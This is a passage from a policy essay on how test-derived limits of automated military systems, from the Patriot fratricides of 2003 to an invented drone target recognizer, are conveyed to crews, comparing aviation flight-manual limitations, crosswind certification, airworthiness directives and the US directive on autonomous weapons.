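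Hawley writes that users either were not told about the problems or were told and did little that was effective, but his study doesn't settle which. Coyle believed that the people who ran Patriot knew it misidentified aircraft, and *Machine Failing* reports that most of its identification problems were well known to operators and to pilots, who feared flying near it. Perhaps the general unreliability was common knowledge while the particular confusion between a descending jet and an anti-radiation missile was not. The Army needed a better way to inform users if they had not heard about the problems, but if they had heard and carried on, it needed an order, with somebody responsible for enforcing it.

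### Competing explanations

Central Command's investigation concluded that the failure of the Tornado's IFF transponder had caused Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it listed the fault as one factor among several. The British board's reading is more convincing. Some transponders will fail across tens of thousands of sorties, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that Mode 4's poor performance in exercises had never led to a robust fix. A transponder failure also does little to explain the loss of the F/A-18 if the computer was tracking something that did not exist.

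The Defense Science Board also emphasized the poor shared picture of the airspace. That explanation fits the Tornado shootdown, because the battery that fired had almost no contact with other units. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries and the command center were communicating, and this reinforced the error. Better links would have helped there only if they had supplied a different kind of evidence, such as the flight's planned route or an Air Force track.

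Automation and training account for more of what happened in both cases. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and argues that doctrine, training and certification can each instill too much trust in a machine. Yet Hawley now doubts that training can fix this. In *Patriot Wars* he argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and stepping in at the right moment, and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably. If he is right, telling the crew about a limit just before a mission will seldom be enough, and someone has to act on it earlier by narrowing the criteria, moving the route or withholding permission to fire.

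*Machine Failing* traces the failures further back to the way the Pentagon buys software. Developers fixed the requirements first and heard from soldiers only near the end, when changes were expensive. The article uses this to challenge the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another will inevitably fail in ways nobody foresaw. It accepts that ghost tracks fit the theory, but says most of the identification problems were known beforehand. Hawley still calls the shootdowns normal accidents, though much of his own evidence is that people had foreseen them.

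Late feedback explains well why the fault stayed in the software. It doesn't explain why unit procedures failed to account for the fault, since a battalion can change a procedure without waiting for new code. That happened because nobody passed on the system's limits. The evidence for this is strongest in the Tornado case, where tighter missile criteria and a different return route were both available. By 2 April, however, the commanders knew that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, and they had acted. CBS News also cites an Army report that Patriot sites across the theater were reporting ballistic missiles that did not exist. It is not clear whether the tactical director had heard about these false tracks.

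### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their engagement authority (the right to permit an engagement), even for self-defense. Patriot could now fire only with an Air Force controller's specific approval. This limit was binding and reached everyone at once, but it was crude, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a controller can answer. Hawley considers that it took Patriot out of the fight, and it did little harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

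The Royal Air Force began implementing recommendations that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work in all failure modes. These steps let aircrew see in time whether the transponder was working.

The US Army added oversight of firing decisions and trained operators on incidents like those of 2003, including how to question the system's classification. It did not substantially lengthen the training, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. The Army also developed a software package, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults. It tried out a larger battalion command post to replace the arrangement in which two people made the decisions inside a van.

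Hawley's team took part in the operational test of this package, for which the test unit trained from late 2005 to the summer of 2006. Fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were again "all-too-frequent". The result is hard to interpret because the unit had arrived poorly prepared and testers rewrote events to work around its weaknesses. A bad score may reflect the software, the crew or both. Operator training is an operating condition, so a test with a poorly trained crew can't show how a well-trained one would do. The Army's evaluation center nevertheless concluded that the new software required more of operators than the current training standard provided.

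The request to release the software mostly did not address these human problems. Hawley describes enormous pressure on his team to support a conditional release, with a promise to fix things later. He took part in the dispute, but the evaluation center's finding supports the substance of his account. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in software tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

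Air defenses have continued to shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024, the Navy cruiser Gettysburg misidentified two F/A-18s and shot one down, according to Task & Purpose's account of the Navy's investigation. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three US fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It did not name the weapon, and the cause was still under investigation.

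The Patriot software test also exposed a gap in the Army's rules. When a test finds a fault in equipment, the program manager must produce a plan to correct it as a condition of release, and an independent evaluator tracks the plan's progress. The evaluator can inform the responsible commands of faults in training or procedures but, in its own judgment, cannot require them to reply. Apparently only the operations staff at Army headquarters could order them to act.

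## Aircraft flight manuals and weapon manuals: limits that bind the user

Patriot's testers could not require crews to act on their findings. Test results have more force in civil aviation. An airliner's manufacturer shows by flight test that the aircraft is safe up to a certain speed and prints a maximum speed in the flight manual. A pilot who deliberately exceeds that maximum breaks the law. The flight manual doesn't govern a learned model, but it is probably the most developed way to make a test limit binding on the person at the controls.

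### How a flight test becomes a duty

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating limitations* (2014), a manufacturer must supply every airliner with a flight manual that gives limits on speed, weight, loading, air temperature and altitude, among other things. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, approves these parts of the manual, and the manufacturer must keep them clearly separate from any unapproved parts.

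The limits in a flight manual come from the evidence that the manufacturer submitted for approval. The FAA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), a guide for manufacturers, advises them to list the extremes of each variable at which they have shown that the aircraft meets the safety rules. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes this a rule in *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and the provisions that follow it, where the extremes for altitude, temperature, wind and runway slope "are those at which compliance" is shown. If the manufacturer has not shown compliance at 55 °C, flight at that temperature is therefore forbidden, even without proof that it is dangerous.

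A separate regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in its approved manual, markings and placards. Because the rule refers to the approved manual, the FAA doesn't need a new regulation for each limit. The rule includes an exception for helicopters using a heliport built over water, which may pass briefly through a forbidden combination of height and speed if they could ditch safely there.

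The FAA's draft revision of *Airplane Flight Manual* advises that a limitation should be explicit, mark a clear boundary, and require the crew or the airline to do something. It recommends words such as "must" and "prohibited" for limitations, and advises against using them elsewhere in the manual, where readers could mistake ordinary advice for a limitation. It also rules out using limitations to describe "shortcomings", so a limitation would read "maximum tailwind 10 knots" rather than "the aircraft is difficult to land in a strong tailwind". The Army's 1991 message about "very long run times" would have met none of these criteria.

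### From a test dive to a mark on a dial

Maximum airspeed shows the whole route, from the test flight to the cockpit.

1. Designers choose a cruising speed and a much higher diving speed, and test pilots explore the aircraft's behavior at high speed.
2. The manufacturer sets the maximum operating speed no higher than the design cruising speed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum operating limit speed*, it must also lie far enough below the diving speed to make it "highly improbable" that a pilot will exceed the diving speed by accident.
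3. The manual gives the maximum, with a statement that pilots may not deliberately exceed it in climb, cruise or descent. Only flight tests and pilot training can have authority to go faster.
4. The manual uses the same units as the cockpit's airspeed indicator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airspeed limitation information* adds that the crew must be able to read and understand the limits easily.
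5. A warning sounds when the aircraft goes too fast. Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a guide to the regulations, quotes the rule that an airliner may not fly commercially without such a device.

Flight manual limits have long been linked to cockpit instruments. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Airspeed Operation Limitation for Transport Category Airplanes* (1962) describes a proposal for a single regulation that would revise the manual's speed statement, change the markings on the airspeed indicator and require an overspeed warning in turbine-powered aircraft. A pilot who has forgotten the manual's limit can still see it marked on the dial, or hear the warning when looking elsewhere.

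The limit also lies well inside the range the manufacturer has examined. If an aircraft has a diving speed of 400 knots and a maximum operating speed of 350, the 50-knot margin allows for gusts and inattention. The invented launcher recognizer has no such margin. Its testers tried camera angles from 30 to 50 degrees, and an angle set at 50 will sometimes reach 53 as the drone turns. A manual writer who followed aviation practice would tell crews to stay between, say, 34 and 46 degrees.

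Aviation sometimes adds a physical barrier. When a landing flap setting is prohibited for noise reasons, the FAA suggests a placard and a crushable guard over that part of the lever's travel. A crew can still break the guard in an emergency, when procedures may allow the setting, but is unlikely to do so by mistake.

### "Demonstrated" does not mean "maximum"

A tested value is not always a limit, and crosswind is the clearest example. Crosswind is the part of the wind that blows across the runway, equal to the wind speed times the sine of the angle between the wind and the runway. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Wind velocities* requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safe takeoffs and landings on a dry runway in a crosswind of at least 20 knots or a fifth of the aircraft's reference stall speed, whichever is greater, but never requires more than 25 knots. An aircraft with a reference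 stall speed of 110 knots therefore needs a demonstration in a crosswind of at least 22 knots.

*Crosswind Certification* (Van Es, 2006), a paper from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, describes tests in which pilots make three takeoffs and three landings in the required wind. The test pilot then judges whether an average pilot could handle the aircraft without exceptional skill. If handling it was close to the most such a pilot could manage, the wind speed goes into the manual as a limit. Otherwise it is listed only as a "demonstrated" crosswind, which records what the testers did but does not forbid flying in stronger crosswinds. The aircraft still has a limit in these cases, but the tests did not find it. Van Es found that nearly all aircraft certified over the previous forty years had only a demonstrated value. The Boeing 737-400's manual, for example, gives 35 knots and adds that this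 is not considered limiting on a dry runway with all engines operating.

A demonstrated crosswind value depends partly on luck and on how the manufacturer measures the wind, so the manuals of two equally capable aircraft can give different values. Manufacturers choose a place and a week when strong wind is likely, but the wind may be weaker than they hoped. One manufacturer took the wind from the aircraft's own navigation data at a height of 10 m, while another used the average wind reported by the control tower. Van Es reports that one of the second manufacturer's aircraft would have had a demonstrated crosswind at least 10 knots higher under the first manufacturer's method.

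Manufacturers can demonstrate landings in a tailwind of more than 10 knots, but the FAA suggests that the flight manual then state that the finding "does not constitute operational approval". An airline needs separate permission to land in such tailwinds.

| Entry in the manual | What the tests established | What a pilot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting crosswind | The strongest crosswind in which the aircraft is safe to handle | Never exceed it |
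| Demonstrated crosswind | Acceptable handling in the strongest crosswind that the manufacturer chose to report | Exceed it, if the airline's own rules allow |
| Demonstrated tailwind above 10 knots | Acceptable handling up to the stated tailwind | Stay at or below 10 knots until the airline has operational approval for more |

Airlines often set the crosswind limit that certification left out. Most of those that van Es surveyed adopted limits no higher than the demonstrated value, and all of them adjusted the limit for wet runways. Most also lowered it for less experienced pilots. But some legally set limits above the demonstrated value. Boeing had given airlines higher figures based on simulator sessions and engineering judgment, without flight tests, because some wanted more choice of airports for diversions. Certification authorities criticized the approach, and van Es warned that simulators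 tend to give optimistic results.

### Which status suits a recognizer

Judging by the test report, the launcher recognizer's range of camera angles is a demonstrated value, because nobody tested the model outside that range. An official who treated the range like an aircraft's demonstrated crosswind might let each squadron decide how far to exceed it.

Automatic landing is a better precedent for a recognizer because testers judge both by how often they succeed over many trials. Manufacturers establish automatic landing performance mainly by simulating many landings and then using flight tests to check that real touchdowns fall within the simulated spread. According to van Es, the crosswind value for automatic landing is always a limit, even on aircraft with no crosswind limit for manual landing.

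Another reason to treat the recognizer's range as binding is that the crew may get no warning when a target falls outside it. A pilot landing by hand in a growing crosswind can feel the controls approach the end of their travel, and can divert. In Shaya's experiment, the network labeled most images of vehicles missing from its library as types it knew.

A binding limit may, however, lie far below what the equipment can do. The Boeing 767-400 had a wind limit of 25 knots for automatic landing although it had landed itself in 40 during tests, and the Fokker 100 had the same limit after managing 38. Van Es attributes the low limits mainly to cost. Airlines use automatic landing chiefly in fog, so they have little need for it in strong winds, and manufacturers don't pay to certify it for them. An army, by contrast, may need its recognizer in a town where nobody has tested it. It is better to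 pay for that test before the war, because a commander will soon be determined to waive a limit that blocks an urgent task.

### A correct limit that the crew did not look up

On 1 June 1999, an American Airlines MD-82 approached Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm crossed the airport. The controller reported wind of 28 knots, gusting to 44. The captain recalled a crosswind limit of 30 knots, realized this applied to dry runways, and settled on 20 for a wet one. The first officer thought it was 25 and took out the manual to check, but the captain signaled him to put it away. Investigators found the limit was 10 knots, because the runway was wet and visibility along it was below 1,800 feet. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and the captain and ten passengers died.

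The crosswind was only one of the causes. Van Es notes that the crew also used enough reverse thrust to make the rudder less effective. But the National Transportation Safety Board listed the decision to continue the approach above the airline's maximum crosswind as a contributing factor.

The limit at Little Rock was correct, precise and binding, and the manual was in the cockpit. The limit still failed because the right number depended on two other conditions, and the crew had to work it out while landing in a storm. A speed limit rarely fails in this way, because the crew can rely on the instrument and the warning instead of memory. The launcher recognizer's limit depends on even more conditions, so someone should combine them before takeoff, using the map and the forecast, and give the crew a single instruction for each part of the route.

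According to the FAA, airline crews also don't normally work from the flight manual it approves, which has become mainly a reference. They use an operating manual with checklists and fuller descriptions. This keeps the approved manual short, but every limit has to be copied correctly from one manual to the other. A recognizer's limit could likewise be dropped or changed at each step between the test report and the crew brief.

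### Correcting the manual

The limits in a manual are sometimes wrong. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Orders Airbus A350 Manual Update Over Freezing Fog Risk* (2025) reports that the A350's manual gave incorrect values for how long the aircraft may taxi in freezing fog. The FAA warned that a crew following these values could suffer several engine surges at a critical moment and lose control.

The remedy was an airworthiness directive, which the FAA issues when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* makes these directives legally enforceable, so an operator who ignores one commits a new violation with every flight. A directive still applies if someone has modified the part of the aircraft it covers. An operator may use another method to remove the danger only if the FAA approves it. The Army's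 independent evaluator had no such power over Patriot's training or procedures.

Directives can be slow. The European agency raised the A350 error in October 2024, but the FAA's directive did not take effect until August 2025. The FAA (2025) also proposed correcting the wrong flap settings and airspeed in another aircraft's emergency procedures, and allowed more than six weeks for public comment before deciding. That pace suits aircraft, which change little from year to year. A force that retrains its recognizer every month would need a faster procedure that is just as legally binding, or a rule that the old permission lapses whenever the version number changes.

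The FAA's draft advises manufacturers to record when a limit came from a directive or a special condition, so that someone revising the manual doesn't delete it without knowing why it was there. A recognizer's manual could likewise give the test behind each limit. Otherwise, an editor preparing the manual for version 4.3 might remove "no rain" because the new camera is waterproof, even though the limit was added because rain blurred the image.

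### Warnings, cautions and notes

The legal duty to obey the flight manual covers civil aircraft only, so armed forces need their own rules. US military flight manuals have a chapter on operating limitations. In Britain, the officials who buy and support an aircraft recommend its limits. An authority within the service that will fly it then issues a Release to Service, which permits crews to fly the type within those limits. This brings the decision closer to the users, which should help the limits reach them. It also means the service that most needs the aircraft decides how tightly to restrict it.

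Civil and military manuals use three grades of notice below limitations, called warning, caution and note. The table gives the FAA's definitions, slightly shortened, and an invented example of each for the launcher recognizer.

| Grade | Meaning | Invented wording |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation | The approved bounds of operation | "Version 4.2 only. Crews must not nominate a target from recognizer output unless the camera points 30 to 50 degrees below the horizontal." |
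| Warning | A procedure that may lead to injury or death if the crew does not follow it | "Confirm each recognized launcher from a second source before requesting an attack. In tests, the recognizer called 3% of other vehicles launchers." |
| Caution | A procedure that may lead to damaged equipment if the crew does not follow it | "Do not descend below the planned safety height to bring the camera within its approved angles. The drone may strike high ground." |
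| Note | A procedure that needs special emphasis | "Search by eye even when the recognizer marks nothing. In tests, it missed 32 of 400 launchers." |

The caution covers a danger that the limitation creates, because a crew determined to stay within the approved angles may fly too low. The note could reasonably be a warning, because an undetected launcher may kill soldiers within its range, and the definition of a warning doesn't specify whose death counts. A writer used to aircraft manuals may think only of the crew, but a recognizer's mistakes mostly endanger people outside the aircraft.

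The grades also rank procedures by the harm that follows from ignoring them, but the harm in an untested condition is unknown. Without tests in rain, nobody can say whether using the recognizer there "may result" in a death. If the writer puts a warning on every untested condition, crews will stop reading them, and the FAA's draft cautions against letting minor information dilute the essential. A general limitation, "use only in the conditions listed", covers all the untested conditions.

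Crews might also find the limit in a weapon tactics manual, which explains how to use an aircraft and its weapons against an enemy. Little of this material is public. The US Air Force classifies its main series, 3-1, and restricts access to much of an unclassified companion series, 3-3. Experienced aircrew and weapons instructors write and revise the manuals, drawing on tests and exercises. They are well placed to turn a viewing angle into a way of approaching a road, but the manuals give guidance. A tactics manual could explain how to keep the camera between 30 and 50 degrees while avoiding ground fire, while the prohibition itself would go in the limitations chapter or in an order.

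### Conditions that the crew cannot read

The strongest objection to copying the flight manual is that a drone crew has no instrument for measuring clutter, whereas a pilot can read airspeed on a dial. The crew may not notice that the farmyard below contains more parked vehicles than any test scene did, or that the launcher is a new variant with a longer cab. Airliner regulations address a similar problem by barring manufacturers from including procedures in the manual that are not under the crew's control. Applied strictly, that rule might exclude half of the recognizer's limit.

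But pilots' information is less exact than the objection assumes. The wind may change between the tower's report and touchdown. The wind on the pilot's navigation display is delayed and isn't corrected to a height of 10 m. Van Es explains that it becomes completely wrong when the pilot straightens the aircraft just before touchdown. Crosswind limits are still useful because airlines can set them cautiously.

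Aviation also uses proxies, conditions a crew can observe in place of one it can't. Pilots cannot measure whether ice is about to form in an engine, so the FAA defines icing conditions as a temperature of 10 °C or below with visible moisture, such as cloud, rain, snow, or fog that cuts visibility to a mile or less. The crew can check for these conditions with a thermometer and a look out of the window. The engine's ice protection must be on whenever they exist or the crew expects them. The definition will often apply when no ice would have formed, but running the protection unnecessarily does far less harm than losing an engine.

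Distance from the nearest mapped building might serve as a proxy for clutter. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews make 200 searches, 40 of them over scenes more crowded than the tests allowed. A rule against using the recognizer within 300 m of a building stops 34 of those 40 searches, along with 30 of the 160 acceptable ones. Scenes that are too crowded then make up about 4% of the 136 remaining searches, down from 20% of the original 200. A real proxy would need its own test, because its value depends on how strongly parked vehicles cluster around buildings in that region.

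Limits on target variants are harder to apply because a crew can't check the variant without first recognizing the vehicle. An intelligence officer may know which launchers the enemy owns, and headquarters could then permit the recognizer only in areas where no types other than A and B have been reported. The crew would not have to identify the variant, but the rule would fail if a new type arrived unnoticed.

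Another approach is to prohibit use in uncertified conditions by default. European rules do this for certain kinds of icing for which an aircraft is not certified. The manual must forbid crews to enter those conditions intentionally, and a crew that encounters them anyway must leave all icing conditions, including those for which the aircraft is certified. Presumably this is so the crew doesn't have to judge where one kind of icing ends and another begins. An equivalent rule for the recognizer would forbid its use over towns and, if the drone drifted over one, require the crew to ignore the recognizer's output until the drone was back over open farmland.

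Flight manuals state extremes and assume that conditions between them are safe. That is reasonable for wind, but Shaya's network did worse at angles between those it had trained on, so a recognizer's manual should list the angles that testers tried and any wide gaps between them. Unlike the weather, an enemy can also exploit a manual's restrictions, for example by parking launchers in towns after learning that crews switch off the recognizer there.

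That last problem is less serious than it appears, because crews who are forbidden to rely on the recognizer may still search by eye and attack what they find. Unlike a crosswind limit, which stops the landing, this limit takes away only one aid. How much that matters depends on staffing. If the force bought the recognizer so that one analyst could watch ten video feeds, nobody will be free to search the town by eye.

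## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the people who translate test results

Civil aviation regulators can make a test result binding on a pilot. For weapons that contain a recognizer, the nearest US equivalent is a Department-wide directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Several of its clauses connect testing with use. Most of these assign duties to very senior officials, who must decide which subordinate will tell a crew what the tests found.

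The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing for particular changes to the directive in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, although it could have issued one without releasing it. The 2023 text therefore seems to be the latest version available to outsiders.

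### One recognizer, three sets of duties

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" does not count as a specific group. The duties attached to the invented launcher recognizer would therefore depend on the equipment around it.

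- On an unarmed drone that sends marked images to an analyst, the directive probably doesn't apply at all, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons.
- On an armed drone whose operator picks each target from the recognizer's output, the system is semi-autonomous. The service must test it, train its operators and write TTPs, but it needs no special approval.
- In a weapon that flies over an area and attacks any launcher it finds, the system is autonomous. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

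The validity limit could be the same in all three cases. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the kill chain itself (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system. That would presumably bring the unarmed drone under the directive.

Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attack are exempt from the senior approval, and this would probably include a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the approval for urgent military need. Weapons must still be tested in both cases, but they skip the senior reviewers' check, before fielding, that operators and commanders have adequate training, tactics, techniques and procedures covering the system's limitations.

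A homing missile that locks on to its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) to make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when its seeker switches on. If a crew departs from those procedures, the missile may attack something nobody selected, even though it is still classified as semi-autonomous.

### What each clause leaves open

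The main testing clause calls for realistic developmental and operational tests, along with training and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Together, these must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The directive sets no figure for "sufficient", but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It also doesn't require anyone to give users a list of the conditions tested.

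The same clause requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Time and place are sensible choices because a machine can measure both, but the constraints come from the commander's intentions, which need not match the test conditions. Suppose a commander orders a two-hour search of a town with a weapon that uses the launcher recognizer. The weapon would satisfy the clause if it stayed over the town and stopped after two hours, even if testers had tried its recognizer only over farmland.

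Another clause closes that gap in principle. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a specialty, must use these weapons in a manner "consistent with their design, testing, certification", training, doctrine and TTPs. This is the closest US policy comes to the flight manual rule, and the commander who ordered the search of the town would be in breach of it. But the directive identifies no equivalent of an airliner's approved manual, where a commander could look up which uses are consistent with a weapon's testing. The commander would have to obtain the test report, which nobody has a stated duty to send, and interpret it.

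The directive requires the services to write and periodically review training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) so that operators and commanders understand the limitations of a system's autonomy under realistic conditions. A service that did this thoroughly would convey most of a system's validated limits to its users. But the directive assigns this work to the secretary of each military department without naming an office to do it, and TTPs are only guidance. The services must also certify that operators have been trained, but this requirement does not cover the planner who chooses the search area or the general who permits the attack.

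After the first operational test, any change to a system must be tested to make sure that critical safety features have not become worse. The service that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring to detect when a change in the design or operational environment calls for more tests. Both provisions suit learned models, which can change with each retraining, but they do not cover the period between noticing a change and finishing the new test. If monitoring showed in November that the enemy had a third type of launcher, and testers could not try the recognizer on it until March, the service would have no explicit duty to warn crews or suspend the old permission in the meantime.

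A weapon needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those previously approved. The officials must therefore have a description of these conditions, but it covers the environments in which the service intends to use the weapon, which may go beyond those tested. The directive does not specify who judges whether a difference is substantial, or whether the combatant commander receives a copy of the approval. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision helped weapon programs by adding a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to advise them. The directive does not provide a comparable group for planners in the field.

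A little-noticed provision could solve part of the problem by requiring anyone who authorizes, directs or carries out the use of these weapons to follow "weapon system safety rules" as well as the law of war and the ROE. The Department defines these rules as guidance from a competent authority on hazards with a significant risk of mishap, including unintended death or injury. "Do not use version 4.2 over built-up areas" would arguably qualify. Unlike TTPs, such a rule would bind the general, the planner and the pilot alike. But the directive doesn't identify the competent authority or require testers to report to it, and safety staff may think of a mishap as a warhead exploding too early and treat misidentified targets as someone else's responsibility.

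### The jobs between test range and order

The directive assigns duties to the most senior posts, such as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees operational testing for the whole Department. It does not mention capability managers, weapons schools or staff planners. The table's rows for these roles describe usual US practice, and titles and duties vary between the services.

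| Role | What they receive | What they write | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental tester | The model and its requirements | Detailed test results and, for AI, model cards | Nobody in the field |
| Operational tester | Near-final equipment with typical crews | A report on how effective and suitable it is | Nobody in the field |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Test plans and results from the larger programs | Test standards, approvals of plans, evaluations | Testers and program offices |
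| Capability manager, who represents future users | Test reports and users' complaints | Requirements and requests for new training or doctrine | Nobody directly |
| Safety authority | Hazard analyses and some test results | Safety rules | Everyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon |
| Fielding authority | Summaries of testing, safety and legal review | Approval, sometimes with conditions | The program, the service and, through the directive, combatant commanders |
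| Weapons school | Manuals, test findings, experience from exercises | Courses and TTPs | Nobody, since TTPs are guidance |
| Staff planner | TTPs, intelligence, maps, forecasts | A draft mission order with its control measures | The unit, once the commander signs |
| Legal adviser | The plan and a description of the weapon | Advice on the attack and on draft ROE | Nobody, until the commander adopts it |

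The testers know the conditions and error rates in detail but cannot give a crew orders. The planner drafts text that will bind the crew, usually from a manual and a map, without a test report. The safety authority is best placed to connect the test results to that text, because it can see the results and write rules that users must obey. The fielding authority could also do this by attaching conditions to its approval, if someone made sure that planners received them.

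The capability manager and the weapons school have little formal power, but a limit can hardly become usable without them. When a tester finds that the launcher recognizer does badly at steep camera angles, an instructor who knows that crews fly steeply when they expect ground fire can tell the tester that crews will spend most of their time at those angles. The legal adviser can help by asking whether anyone has tried the recognizer in a place like the one in the plan. The adviser needs the answer to judge the risk to civilians, and the question may be how the staff first learn that a limit exists.

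### How the limit shrinks

Suppose the launcher recognizer's 400 test images of launchers were taken at two ranges of camera angle. At 30 to 40 degrees, the model found 240 of 250 launchers, or 96%. At 40 to 50 degrees, it found 128 of 150, or about 85%. It still found 92% overall, which meets a requirement of 90%, and an operational test report then condenses many such results into a judgment that the equipment is effective. A crew flying at 45 degrees would be using a recognizer that fails the requirement, even though nobody has written anything false. Testers could prevent this loss of information with little extra work by always reporting the result for the worst tested condition beside the average.

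The breakdown by angle may remain in a classified annex. A planner who can open the annex only in a secure room will not have it at hand when drawing a route on a less secure network, and an allied headquarters may not be allowed to see it. The planner may not know the breakdown exists.

A different loss occurs when officials call an equipment fault a training issue, as Hawley found they did with Patriot. The directive offers some protection against this. Before a service fields a weapon that needs senior approval, the reviewers must verify that the service has demonstrated that its training, tactics, techniques and procedures let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Properly applied, this rule would require a test of trained crews, which nobody ran for Patriot. For other weapons, a service need only certify that its operators have had the training, even though a trained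 operator may still be unable to catch the model's mistakes.

Late delivery is a bigger problem when software changes often. If engineers retrain a recognizer every month and the service revises its manual once a year, a crew following the manual will be five or six versions behind on average. The directive requires only periodic review of tactics, techniques, and procedures.

According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) questioned officials on ten of the Department's more than 300 AI projects, which included software that identifies targets on the battlefield. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few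 to estimate a rate for the Department, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet. The guidelines GAO applied come from a 2021 memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished from a department instruction. Still, the office that manages education on those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, so a team that has found a risk has few people to ask about it.

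### The case for saying less

Officials have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. An enemy who learned that the recognizer misses launchers at steep angles could force drones to fly at those angles. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department would not discuss how it had applied the approval process to any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still sharing little information.

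Secrecy justifies withholding the limit from the public, because the enemy could read anything published, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from a crew that already handles secret radio codes. An order can also give the rule without the reason for it. Someone who captured an order to "search only west of the river" would learn very little about the recognizer. The commander who may waive that rule does need the reason, because nobody can weigh an unknown error rate against an urgent task.

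The Department's own leaders believe it classifies information badly. In October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An earlier Air Force notice described high error rates and frequent overclassification. Feinberg was promoting software that helps officials classify documents, and the published passages do not mention test reports. Even so, a secrecy marking is weak evidence that anyone weighed what the enemy would gain from the information against what the crew would lose without it.

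Sending crews the full test report could overload them. If an aircraft carried five recognizers, each with seven entries in its limit like the launcher recognizer, the crew brief would contain 35 statements. The crew at Little Rock had no time to combine the conditions, but a planner could do so before takeoff and might reduce them to one instruction for each recognizer. Somebody has to select what the crew receives, and a planner who knows the mission will do that better than an official who shortened the report a year earlier.

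The need for speed is a good argument against a slow approval process, but it doesn't justify leaving out the limit, because testers already have the list of tested conditions on the day they finish and could send it with the software. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes a speech in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." A unit that waits for a recognizer may lose soldiers to launchers that it failed to find, and under a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Testing in new conditions does take time, and a commander may reasonably decide to go ahead without it, but that decision is better if the commander knows that nobody has tried the recognizer in a town.

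### Changes under way in 2026

Staff planners and legal advisers work from targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack, more than from the directive. The Pentagon approved a revised version of the doctrine in April 2026 but has not released it, although it is unclassified. The latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the new text, and NDTV carried their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems. The chapter acknowledges the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

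A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. Hawley's doubts about human monitoring apply to that future, so someone would have to build a limit on camera angles into the software or the order beforehand. Bloomberg's account does not mention any requirement to tell planners which conditions were tested, and outsiders can't check whether the doctrine contains one.

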